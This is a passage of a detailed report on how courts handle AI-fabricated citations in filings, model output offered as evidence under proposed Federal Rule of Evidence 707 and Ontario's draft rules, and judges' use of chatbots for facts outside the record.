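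Other lists are less strict about what they include. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but denied that AI had written that section. The court did not decide whether it had, and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations either way. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) found that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence had nevertheless listed the case as a documented AI incident.

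### Bans, disclosure, certification or the existing rules

Some judges have tried to keep AI out of filings. In 2023 Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, barred lawyers and unrepresented parties from using it to prepare them, but exempted legal and internet search engines. Much of the risk now comes from tools the exemption covers. Forey and the Crown prosecutor, or reports about them, pointed to ordinary web searches, and in *United States v. Farris* the faulty material came from CoCounsel, an AI tool inside Westlaw. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that the two briefs in *Farris* contained quotations found in no legal authority. A judge also cannot reliably detect a breach of a ban unless the output contains errors, which existing rules already cover.

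A disclosure rule requires filers to tell the court whether they used AI. This might help a court decide which briefs to check first, but AI is now built into so much office and research software that honest filers would nearly always have to say yes, and the judge would learn little. The people most likely to file fabrications are also those who didn't read what they filed, so their disclosures may be just as unreliable.

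Disclosure makes more sense for evidence, because a model can rewrite a witness's account without leaving a citation to look up. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarizing a Guardian report, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. In England, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposes no declaration for uses such as transcription and spell-checking. Its main proposal, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*, is that lawyers declare that AI did not generate the content of trial witness statements, which would in effect ban that use. For written legal arguments, the council suggests that lawyers' existing duties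 may be sufficient.

A certification rule makes filers vouch that their documents have been checked. After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit drafted a rule that would have required each filer to certify either that nobody had used generative AI to prepare the document or that a human had checked the AI-generated text. The court received 13 comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accuracy, and decided against adopting the rule. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court warned that "I used AI" will not excuse conduct that would otherwise deserve a penalty.

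The court tested that position in *Fletcher*. Heather Hersh, a lawyer appealing a penalty against a colleague, filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly. They fined her $2,500 under Rule 46(c) and their inherent power. The existing rules were enough to punish her but hadn't deterred her, and Elrod acknowledged that the problem was getting worse.

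A certificate might not have deterred Hersh either. In June 2025, after a judge in another case found that she had acted recklessly, she swore that her firm had taken measures to reinforce diligence and candor. She filed the faulty brief about three months later. If that sworn statement did so little, a standard form that lawyers sign with every brief seems unlikely to do more.

Florida's rule on legal citations applies whether or not the signer of a filing used AI. Several local courts had adopted their own disclosure and certification orders, but the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) replaced these from June 15, 2026 and barred local courts from imposing new ones. Under the amended state rule, everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and courts can impose penalties up to dismissal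 if that is untrue.

This seems the best of the four approaches for legal citations, because it applies to every filing and the judge never has to find out which software the filer used. But "accurately cited" might not cover a real case that the filer describes wrongly, and it would not cover Aarons's invented witnesses, since they are not legal authorities. For those, a Florida court would have to use an older part of the rule, under which the signer represents that there are good grounds for the document.

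There is little evidence that any of these rules reduces fabrications, and clients have suffered for their lawyers' mistakes. Berg (2026) reported in *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs* that the Alabama Supreme Court threw out an appeal over the lawyer's briefs. In *Farris*, a man appealing his sentence lost his appointed lawyer partway through, although the court refused to pay the lawyer, according to State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

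### People without lawyers

People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US cases on Charlotin's list, or about 59%. They may use chatbots more, or get caught more easily.

Litigants without lawyers have fewer means of checking what they file. In an English tax appeal that the High Court summarized, Mrs. Harber submitted nine invented decisions, which she said a friend in a solicitor's office had given her. When the tribunal told her the decisions did not exist, she asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's cases were real. She had not known that anyone can read judgments free online.

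The penalties can still be severe. In *Fletcher*, Elrod cited a Mississippi case in which a judge ordered a man suing Amazon to pay the costs of answering his fabricated citations. A Missouri court dismissed an appeal because the litigant had cited fake cases. But leniency also burdens the other side, which has to search for each case and may have no more money than the person who cited it.

A ban on AI is hardest on litigants without lawyers, since a chatbot may be the only help they can afford. An accuracy rule lets them keep using one, but Florida's version is strict. Its requirement of good grounds applies only "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but its requirement on citations has no such qualification, so an honest mistake in a citation breaches the rule. Judges can soften this by choosing a light penalty or none. Courts could also print the addresses of free case databases on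 their forms and give a warning before a first penalty. KANW (2026) reports that New Mexico is drafting separate guidelines for litigants without lawyers.

### How often the tools are wrong

The most quoted error rates for commercial legal research tools are still the 17% to 33% found by Stanford researchers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) repeated these figures in June. They come from tests of 2024 products, so they are better treated as historical than current.

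The two newer tests described earlier are hard to compare because Das and colleagues, like the Stanford researchers, counted faulty answers, while Liu and colleagues counted faulty citations. An answer may contain several citations or none, so estimating how many briefs will contain a faulty citation requires the second kind of count.

If a brief has 30 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being fabricated, the chance that at least one is fabricated is about 45% (1 − 0.98^30). If somebody checks every citation and catches 95% of the fabricated ones, each citation has a 0.1% chance of being fabricated and getting through (2% × 5%), and the chance that at least one of the 30 does so falls to about 3%. At the fabrication rates Liu and colleagues measured, the chance of at least one fabrication before any checking would be about 31% for the best ChatGPT model (1.23% per citation)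 and 87% for GPT-5.1 (6.57%).

Real fabrications cluster in the work of people who check nothing, as the 18 in the Qatari bank case suggest, so they are not independent. At the same average rate, clustering means that fewer briefs contain fabrications, but each affected brief contains more of them.

The 95% is also an assumption, and the actual rate depends on what the checker does. A database search might catch 95% of nonexistent cases, but not of misdescribed ones. Asking the chatbot that wrote the brief, as the lawyer in *Mata* did, might catch nothing.

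If the opponent made a second independent check of the same quality, the 3% would fall to about 0.15%. But the opponent may be using the same tools. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified the lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute because both filed briefs with AI-generated mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

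### How a clerk can check a brief

A clerk can start by listing every citation in a table, with the exact words the brief quotes, the claim each citation is meant to support, and any reference to the evidence. Elrod's order to Hersh was organized this way, which made the errors hard to explain away. The clerk then works through four checks.

1. **Existence.** Look up the citation by number in a legal database and compare the name, court and date. *El Gendi* fails at once, because its number belongs to the business rates case. Then search by name, since the filer may have mistyped the number of a real case. A search result is not proof. After Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling, Westlaw and Lexis both briefly loaded its text, with working links to other fake cases. Get the case from the database, and don't accept a copy from the filer.

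2. **Quotation.** Open the case and search for a few distinctive words from the quotation. If they are there, check that they are the court's own view, and not a dissent or the court's summary of a losing argument. Quotations from the other side's brief need the same check, because one of Hersh's fabrications was a concession that her opponent had never made.

3. **Holding.** Read the cited page and enough around it to see who won and why. Hersh cited a case as reversing a penalty that it had actually affirmed. This is the slowest check, so begin with the cases the decision might rest on. A chatbot is a poor substitute. In Demir's test, models often picked a holding from the list when none was right. Summaries by people can be wrong as well. The High Court's appendix gives the *Mata* penalty as $5,000 on each lawyer and on the firm, when it was a single $5,000 that they owed jointly.

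4. **Record.** Compare every witness the brief names with the list of people who testified. That would have exposed Aarons's four invented witnesses in minutes. Then open the transcript at the cited page to see whether the witness said what the brief claims. If a factual claim has no page reference, ask the filer for one.

The first two checks are quick enough to do for every citation, and software can help with them. The other two take judgment and time, so a busy court will have to do them on only a sample of citations. But when a judge intends to sign an order one side has drafted, or to copy a passage from a brief into an opinion, the court should do all four checks on every citation in that text, because the lawyer's errors would become the court's.

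When something fails, the clerk should give the judge the table rather than quietly leave the bad citation out. The judge can then list the problems in an order, send it to both sides and ask the signer how each one got there, without assuming that AI was responsible. If the signer files a corrected brief, the clerk has to check the whole brief again. In a California case that the High Court described, the lawyers removed the two fake citations the judge had pointed out but left about half a dozen other AI errors in the new version.

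## Ruling on model output offered as evidence

A clerk can check a brief against the judgments and testimony it cites. When a party offers a model's own answer as proof, such as a chatbot's estimate that a bakery lost $25,000 in profits, there is often no source to check. The judge has to decide whether the process that produced it is good enough for a jury to hear the answer. American judges have long made that kind of decision about human experts, and most of the argument since 2023 has been about how far the rules for experts should apply to model output.

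### What Rule 702 asks of an expert

An ordinary witness describes what she saw or did. An expert may give an opinion based on specialized knowledge. The judge screens that opinion first because jurors can find it hard to tell a sound technical opinion from a bad one. Under Rule 702, the expert's knowledge must help the fact-finder, and the testimony must meet the three conditions described earlier: sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application.

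An accountant estimating the bakery's lost profits could fail each of the last three requirements separately. She might look at only three weeks of receipts. She might have plenty of receipts but assume that every lost day would have matched the best day on record. Or she might use a sensible method but forget that the bakery is closed on Mondays.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said that trial judges assessing an expert's method can ask whether it has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it produces errors, whether any standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. None of these Daubert factors is decisive by itself. Since a 1999 decision about a tire analyst, judges have also applied them to experts who aren't scientists. Some states, including New York, use the older *Frye* test,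 which depends on general acceptance alone.

A chatbot's answer does not fit these factors well. Researchers often test language models, but an error rate applies only to the task tested. The rates described earlier for legal citations do not show how often the same model misjudges a bakery's sales.

Until December 2023, the text of Rule 702 did not state how sure a judge had to be that expert testimony met the rule's conditions. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that many courts had been treating those conditions as questions of weight for the jury. A judge might let an accountant with three weeks of receipts testify and leave the other side to expose her thin data in cross-examination. Under the amended text, the judge must find that the conditions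 are more likely than not met before the jury hears the expert.

### Experts who used a chatbot

Rule 702 applies in full when an expert uses a model to help reach a conclusion. The other side can ask which program she used, what she typed and how she checked the answer. So far, courts have focused mostly on how much of the opinion came from the model.

In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius in 2023, an expert offered a 172-page valuation report that an AI program had written on his instructions in 72 hours. He estimated that a person would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write it. The judge excluded the report.

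A language model contributed much less in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a case in the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York. A beneficiary of a family trust complained that the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas too long, and his expert calculated what the trust would have earned by selling it and investing the money. The expert testified that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his figures. He could not remember what he had typed, and he could not explain how Copilot worked or which sources it had drawn on.

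The judge, Jonathan Schopf, tried Copilot himself. He asked what $250,000 invested in a certain Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. Copilot answered $949,070.97. Asked the same question on two other court computers, it answered $948,209.63 on one and about $951,000 on the other. Schopf concluded that the variation alone called Copilot's reliability into question. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it.

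The three answers differ by about 0.3%, which is too little to matter in most damages claims, and even identical answers could all have been wrong. The stronger reason to reject the cross-check was that the prompt was missing, so nobody could repeat what the expert had done. He also didn't need a chatbot, since anyone with the fund's published returns can do this calculation in a spreadsheet, which gives the same answer every time.

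In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal judge in New York allowed testimony from an expert who had used ChatGPT. The expert had written his report on the design of a hand tool from his own experience before he asked ChatGPT, whose answer supported his opinion. He would have reached the same opinion without it. That seems a good test of whether a judge needs to examine the model, although it depends on the expert being honest about the order of events.

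*Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) involved model-generated citations rather than figures. In a challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, the state's attorney general filed a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. It cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting and had not caught the errors. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that he had not meant to mislead, but she excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. Citing fake sources, she wrote, "shatters his credibility with this Court". She also suggested that a lawyer's duty of reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

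Another federal court reacted more mildly a few months later. In a copyright suit by music publishers against the AI company Anthropic, an Anthropic employee's declaration cited a real article with the wrong title and authors. The company's lawyers had used its model, Claude, to format the reference. The judge struck only the paragraph that relied on the article. The different penalties make sense, since the misdescribed article exists and the other side can read it.

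A clerk can catch errors like Hancock's by looking up each citation, as with a brief. That check would not have helped in *Weber*, where the other side needed the prompt, the program version and a record of every attempt, including any answers the expert discarded.

### Output that arrives without an expert

The expert in *Weber* at least had to admit under oath that he had forgotten his prompt. A party can avoid such an admission by calling a witness who is not an expert. For example, a police employee might testify that he ran a photograph through facial recognition software and got the defendant's name. Furman describes such a witness as someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. It is unclear whether Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, applies to the employee, because he is not giving an expert opinion of his own.

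Two other rules make the route easier. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person establish the same thing in a signed certificate, so no witness has to appear. Authentication requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. A judge who thought a program had a 40% chance of being accurate would have to exclude its output under Rule 702, but could still admit it under the authentication rules if a reasonable juror could find the program accurate.

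Judges can still exclude model output under other rules. Rule 701 bars lay witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. But an employee testifying about a model's output can say that he is only repeating what the screen displayed, and Rule 403 favors admitting relevant evidence.

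The ban on hearsay applies to statements by people, so it does not keep out model output. Furman's committee thought the ban a poor fit for AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, disagrees. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, and that the simplest fix is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI.

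Bellin's proposal would keep such testimony out unless the party offering it found an exception. Judges know the hearsay exceptions well, which is an advantage over a new test, but the exceptions were written with people in mind. A company that routinely stored its chatbot's sales forecasts might argue that they were business records, which courts admit because employees have reasons to keep them accurately. Careful record-keeping is not evidence that the forecasts were reliable, so the judge would still need some way to assess that.

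### Proposed Rule 707

The committee proposed a short new rule, Rule 707. It had considered adding a subdivision to Rule 702 but decided against it, partly because courts were still adjusting to the 2023 amendment. Under the draft it published in August 2025, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". The facial recognition match would therefore have faced the same test as a human examiner's opinion that two photographs show the same man.

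The committee had voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. Furman stressed that publishing the draft created no presumption that the rule would go forward. After two hearings and 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline, the committee counted 3 comments in favor of the draft as written, 27 in favor with changes and 27 opposed.

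Much of the criticism concerned scope. Read literally, "machine-generated" covers faxes, emails and data copied from a phone, which courts have handled for years without trouble. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested replacing the term with "computer-generated conclusions." It was also unclear which instruments counted as simple. Other commenters disliked borrowing Rule 702's conditions. Testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for its January 15 hearing objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit algorithms, and urged the committee to write separate standards.

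The sharpest dispute was over whether the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy center that promotes free enterprise, shared the committee's goals but argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence by showing lawyers who had assumed they needed an expert how to do without one. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

Roth is right about the current text, since nothing in it clearly requires an expert. The foundation's worry is about how lawyers and judges behave, and whether it is justified depends on what judges do now with AI output offered without an expert. Rule 707 would make this evidence easier to admit if judges usually exclude it, but somewhat harder if they usually admit it after the light authentication check. Nobody seems to have counted how often judges do either, and counting would be hard because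 a judge who admits such evidence without an objection may never write a ruling about it.

That gap also weakens the argument that the rule is premature. Above the Law, a legal news site, reported that plaintiffs' class action lawyers and companies' in-house lawyers both objected to the draft at the January hearing, and the site called the rule's target "a problem that's not a problem". But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A company facing a large damages claim can hire its own specialist to challenge a forecast, but a criminal defendant with an overworked public defender often cannot. The shortage of written rulings is therefore weak evidence that AI output is not being used against such defendants.

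### The May 2026 redraft

At its May 7, 2026 meeting, the committee considered several rewrites and preferred a five-part version that would govern "a product of artificial intelligence" offered without an expert witness.

Part (a) copies the four conditions from Rule 702 into the new rule, so a judge no longer has to look them up elsewhere. The party offering the evidence must establish each one. Like the 2025 version, part (a) applies only to evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness, so it does not cover, for example, an email sorted by a spam filter.

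The main change is part (b), which ordinarily requires the party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof that the output meets the last three conditions, such as the committee's draft note's examples of convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate. The wording is a compromise between commenters who wanted an expert in every case and those who expected that AI might one day be able to validate itself, and it leans heavily toward the first group.

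The committee acknowledged that, under the draft of Rule 707, a party could use an expert to get machine output admitted and then present it at trial without one. The jury would then see a figure with no witness to be cross-examined about it. The opponent could still call its own expert or show that the system had produced inconsistent output, and the note recommends that judges consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong. Allowing the output at trial without an expert still seems a weakness in the draft, since the case for the rule began with the difficulty of cross-examining a machine.

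Under part (c), the evidence is admissible only if the party offering it gives its opponent reasonable notice, early enough for a fair chance to respond. The earlier version addressed notice only in the committee's note. Part (d) exempts facts that a court may judicially notice under Rule 201.

Part (e) takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 act of Congress. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The definition now clearly excludes faxes, but it arguably covers a spreadsheet that projects next month's sales, because the spreadsheet makes a prediction for an objective somebody chose. The old complaint about breadth is therefore weaker but still applies.

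The draft note lists five matters that judges would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are sufficient, including whether the training data represents the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it;
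- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose.

The note also covers systems that nobody can explain. These include language models, since even a developer cannot fully trace why a model produced one figure and not another. In most such cases the judge should find that the party has not proved the method reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Admission of language model output would therefore depend largely on testing. Meeting the reliability standard would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), which would no longer be enough on its own.

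### Where the drafts stand

The committee did not send the redraft out for comment. The changes were large enough to require a second round of comment, but Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee that reviews the committee's proposals, suggested that technology experts and lawyers first examine the draft at the fall meeting. They were also to advise on whether the courts need such a rule.

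That meeting took place in Boston on October 15, 2026. Published accounts concentrate on deepfakes, and Rule 707 is still a draft. Furman had told the committee in May that a rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. Proposals go out for comment each August, so the earliest realistic date for Rule 707 is now December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) also put any version more than three years away in May. Even 2029 may be optimistic, because Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (undated) describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

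Deepfakes raise the question of whether a recording is what the party says it is, rather than whether a model's reasoning can be trusted. Under Rule 901, a witness who recognizes the people in a video can usually get it admitted, even if a forger made it. A working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would require a challenger to first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's reporter has proposed listing clues that could support a challenge, such as inconsistent timestamps or a missing original file. At the October meeting, OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. If she is right,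 challengers will have to rely on that kind of circumstantial evidence, and a careful forger will leave less of it. The committee has not approved the draft, partly because only 15 of 931 federal judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, though that figure leaves out fakes that nobody questioned.

### A chatbot's estimate of lost profits

The bakery from the first section can show how the May 2026 draft's factors would work in a court that had adopted it. The cold room failure closed the shop for ten days, but this time the bakery has no accountant. The owner pastes two years of daily receipts into a chatbot, explains what happened and asks how much profit she lost. The chatbot gives a figure of $25,000. She wants to give the jury the printout and describe how she got it.

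The business owner might argue that Rule 707 does not apply. Courts have long let owners estimate their own lost profits without qualifying as experts, so Rule 702 might not have applied if she had given the same figure herself. But that practice rests on what an owner knows from running the business, and she doesn't know how the chatbot reached $25,000. A judge should therefore treat the printout as a forecast from an outside analyst.

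**Inputs.** The receipts are a good start, since two years of them cover every season twice. The judge would also want to see the prompt, because "How much profit did I lose because of this company's negligence?" would probably produce a larger number than "Estimate the sales this shop would have made on these ten days". The training data is a harder problem, because a general chatbot learned from a broad mixture of text and nobody can say how well it represents small bakeries. This would matter less if the chatbot had written and run a short program to average her receipts, because an accountant could then check the program.

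High scores on general tests would not do much to validate the chatbot's estimate. The bakery could run a better test on its own records, which cover two years, or 73 separate ten-day periods. For each period, someone could hide the receipts, ask the chatbot to estimate the missing sales from the rest, and compare the answer with what the shop really took. The usual size of the miss would give the judge an error rate. The chatbot's figure could be useful if it usually missed by $1,500, but would be of little use if it usually missed by $9,000.

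Even good test results would cover only the chatbot's sales forecasts. Suppose the shop normally takes $2,500 a day. Ten days of lost sales come to $25,000, the chatbot's figure for lost profits. But a closed bakery buys less flour and butter and pays fewer hourly wages. If those savings are 60% of sales, she saved $15,000 and lost $10,000 in profit. In that case, the chatbot gave her lost sales instead of lost profits, and 73 successful tests of its sales forecasts would not have revealed the error.

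**Records.** The owner has a printout of the answer, but she also needs the full conversation, the model's name, version and settings, and the exact file she pasted in. She should also have run the question many times and kept every result. If 20 runs gave figures from $9,000 to $31,000, the printout shows only one result from a wide range, and the jury should know that. The company may have withdrawn that version of the model before the trial, and then nobody can repeat the test.

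**Independent testing and access.** A chatbot is easier to test independently than much forensic software, because the refrigeration company can buy the same subscription and enter the same receipts. Its lawyers could almost certainly find a prompt that produces $4,000. Outside researchers also test popular chatbots heavily, though probably not on estimating a bakery's lost profits. The company could not inspect the model itself, but a court might reasonably decide that being able to repeat the test matters more.

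In federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify normally gives the other side a written report with her opinions, the reasons for them, the facts she considered, her qualifications and her pay. The owner could ask the chatbot to explain its answer, but the fluent reasons it generates may not describe how it produced the figure. The company would need the actual arithmetic, in a spreadsheet or code that it could check line by line.

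The printout fails on these facts because the owner has no expert and nothing about a ten-day closure is exceptional. If somebody had run the 73 tests, she could argue that they were the "other proof" that part (b) allows, but she would probably need someone with statistical training to run and defend them, and that person would be an expert.

The strongest practical objection to requiring an expert for small claims is that hiring an accountant to prove a $10,000 loss may not be worth the cost. Here the owner can prove her loss more cheaply by testifying from her own receipts that she usually sells $2,500 a day and subtracting the expenses she saved. The company can question her about both numbers. A jury can follow that calculation, so the chatbot's reliability no longer matters, even if it helped her work out the method.

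Without Rule 707, the result is less predictable. One judge might exclude the printout under Rule 701, reasoning that the owner cannot use a machine to give an opinion that she could not give herself. Another might find her testimony that she pasted in the right receipts enough to authenticate the printout, and let the jury decide how much weight to give the figure. Judges can already ask the five questions. They could also order both sides to disclose before trial any AI output they plan to offer, which would give the company time to find the confusion between sales and profits.

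### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules for evidence that differ depending on whether a party admits that AI produced it. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes the rules, based on a summary by the committee's chairman, Justice Peter Lauwers of the province's Court of Appeal. When a party discloses that AI produced some or all of an item of evidence, the court may require the party to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence that the result is valid and reliable. Judges would pay particular attention to unrepresentative samples and to bias of the kind that Ontario's human rights law prohibits.

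If a court instead finds that an item is AI-generated and the party did not disclose this, it would presume the item inadmissible. The committee had deepfakes in mind, but as Wilbur describes it, the presumption covers any undisclosed AI content, so it might also apply to a chatbot's forecast that an accountant presented as her own work. This gives parties a strong reason to disclose, provided there is a fair chance that nondisclosure would be discovered.

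The Ontario test, on this account, does not depend on whether an expert is testifying. The American draft would judge the bakery's estimate under Rule 707 if the owner offered it and under Rule 702 if an accountant did, which some commenters thought an awkward way to treat the same number. But the Ontario test gives courts more discretion, since a court "may" demand proof of reliability, while Rule 707 would require that proof from the party offering the evidence in every case it covers.

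Ontario has also dealt more directly with prompts. Lauwers gives the example of asking a model to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the employee's lack of productivity. The second wording steers the answer. But a lawyer's prompts can also reveal her strategy, and legal privilege may protect them, so the draft would not give the other side an automatic right to see them. Lauwers told Wilbur that a party can keep its prompts private, but that the court may then not admit the evidence.

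This is a sensible compromise, because the party that benefits from the output decides whether the secrecy is worth it. It would also encourage experts to save their prompts. The expert in *Weber* had nothing to hand over, and a judge applying Ontario's approach could have excluded his cross-check for that reason, without querying Copilot.

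## Looking up facts outside the record

In *Weber*, Judge Schopf typed an investment question into Copilot to test a program that a witness had used. A judge may also ask a chatbot a question because she wants the answer, as the judge in the bakery's case did when she asked whether butter is still usable after two days at 15°C. The parties disagree about that. A court can properly accept a fact from outside the record mainly through judicial notice.

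### What a court may accept without proof

Federal Rule of Evidence 201 allows judicial notice only of a fact that is "not subject to reasonable dispute". The University of Iowa's *Article II. Judicial Notice (Rule 201)* gives two ways to meet that test. The fact must be either generally known in the area the trial court serves or accurately and readily determinable "from sources whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". A judge in Chicago could take judicial notice that Lake Michigan lies east of the city, and any judge could do so, from a calendar, of the fact that March 3, 2025 was a Monday.

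A judge may take judicial notice of a fact on her own initiative, and must do so if a party asks and supplies the necessary information. Notter (2025), in *Why Trial Lawyers Should Take Greater Notice of Rule 201*, recommends the rule as an underused shortcut. It lets a lawyer establish a fact without calling a witness, but it also leaves the other side with no one to cross-examine, which is why the rule is so narrow.

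A party who asks in time can argue about whether judicial notice is proper and what the court should notice. If the judge noticed the fact without warning, the party can still ask to be heard afterwards. Many state rules, including Tennessee Courts' *Rule 201*, give a similar right. An evidence-law text, in *§ 44.04 Procedural Issues*, treats the hearing as required by constitutional due process. But the party has to request the hearing, and it can't do that if it doesn't know the judge consulted a chatbot.

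Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge in a civil case must tell jurors to accept a judicially noticed fact as conclusive. In a criminal case, the judge must tell them that they may accept it as conclusive or not, so a prosecutor cannot use judicial notice to stop the jury from deciding part of the charge. Appeals courts can also notice facts, but *§ 44.04 Procedural Issues* describes a limit on this in criminal appeals where the prosecution offered no evidence at trial on an essential element of the crime.

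### Facts about the case and facts about the world

Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts. North Dakota Courts, in a note to the state's version of the rule, describes these as the facts of the particular case, which parties normally prove with formal evidence. Legislative facts help a court interpret the law or make policy, and no evidence rule governs how a judge finds them.

*§ 44.02 Adjudicative and Legislative Facts* takes a standard example, *Hawkins v. United States*, from the drafters of Rule 201. The Supreme Court kept an old privilege against spouses' testimony in criminal cases, partly because it assumed that hostile testimony would "be likely to destroy almost any marriage". Because that was a claim about marriages in general, Rule 201 would give neither side a right to be heard on it.

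The same claim can be either kind of fact, depending on how the court uses it. Suppose the bakery's judge asks a chatbot how quickly refrigeration companies usually respond to weekend calls. The answer is an adjudicative fact if she uses it to find that this company was slow, and a legislative fact if she uses it to shape a general rule about repair contracts. An invented statistic could do more harm in the general rule, because later courts may follow it, yet the parties have less protection there. Judges would do well to give the parties notice of any legislative fact that matters to the result, even though Rule 201 doesn't require it.

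### The ban on private investigation

Judges also have ethical duties about how they learn facts. Under Rule 2.9(C) of the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, a judge "shall not investigate facts in a matter independently" and may consider only the evidence presented and facts open to judicial notice. The Model Code binds state judges where their state has adopted it, and federal judges have a separate code.

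The association applied this rule to the internet in Formal Opinion 478 (2017). Judges may do legal research online but generally may not look up adjudicative facts, such as who did what, when and with what motive, according to a summary in ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* One reason is that information on the web may be "fleeting, biased, misleading and sometimes downright false", as quoted in the American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018). The opinion's first guideline is to ask whether the information is necessary, according to the American Inns of Court's *ABA Issues Opinion on Judges’ Use of Internet for Factual Research*.

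ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* reports that the opinion also covers clerks and interns, so judges can't avoid the ban by having them do the search. A judge who wants to take judicial notice of online court records must make sure they concern the same person and tell the parties beforehand.

The opinion is older than ChatGPT, but the rule doesn't depend on the technology. A comment to the rule extends the ban to information in every medium, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Rules* (2015) adopt that comment and specify that it concerns adjudicative facts. The rule forbids investigating as well as relying on what the investigation finds, so a judge who asks about the butter has broken it before she reads the answer.

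Rule 2.9's exceptions for outside experts and court staff would not cover the butter question, even if the judge argued that a chatbot is more like an adviser than a website. A judge may get written advice from a disinterested outside expert, but only on the law, and only after telling the parties whom she will consult and about what. She may consult her own staff privately, but must make reasonable efforts to avoid receiving facts that are not in the record.

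### Why a chatbot is not a source

A chatbot's answer is poor support for a judge's claim that a fact is generally known. The model is trained on text from all over the world, including specialist text, so it can answer questions that hardly anyone could answer from memory, and its answer is weak evidence of what people in her district know. If she had to ask, that is also some evidence that the fact isn't generally known.

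The other ground depends on the quality of the source. The invented cases and shifting answers described earlier give a party good reason to question a chatbot, even when a particular answer is right. There is also no page that the party can open to check the answer.

A judge loses very little by consulting an almanac instead of a chatbot, even though current models answer most simple factual questions correctly and almanacs contain mistakes too. If a fact is beyond dispute, a calendar, official record or standard reference will nearly always settle it. If she can find the answer only by asking a chatbot, the fact is probably not one she may take judicial notice of.

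A chatbot can still help the judge find the right source. It might tell her which agency keeps hourly temperature readings and which weather station is nearest to the bakery. She then opens the agency's record and takes judicial notice of that. This is safest with narrow questions, because a chatbot asked about Saturday's weather may also add that butter spoils quickly in a warm room.

### Dictionaries, maps and search engines

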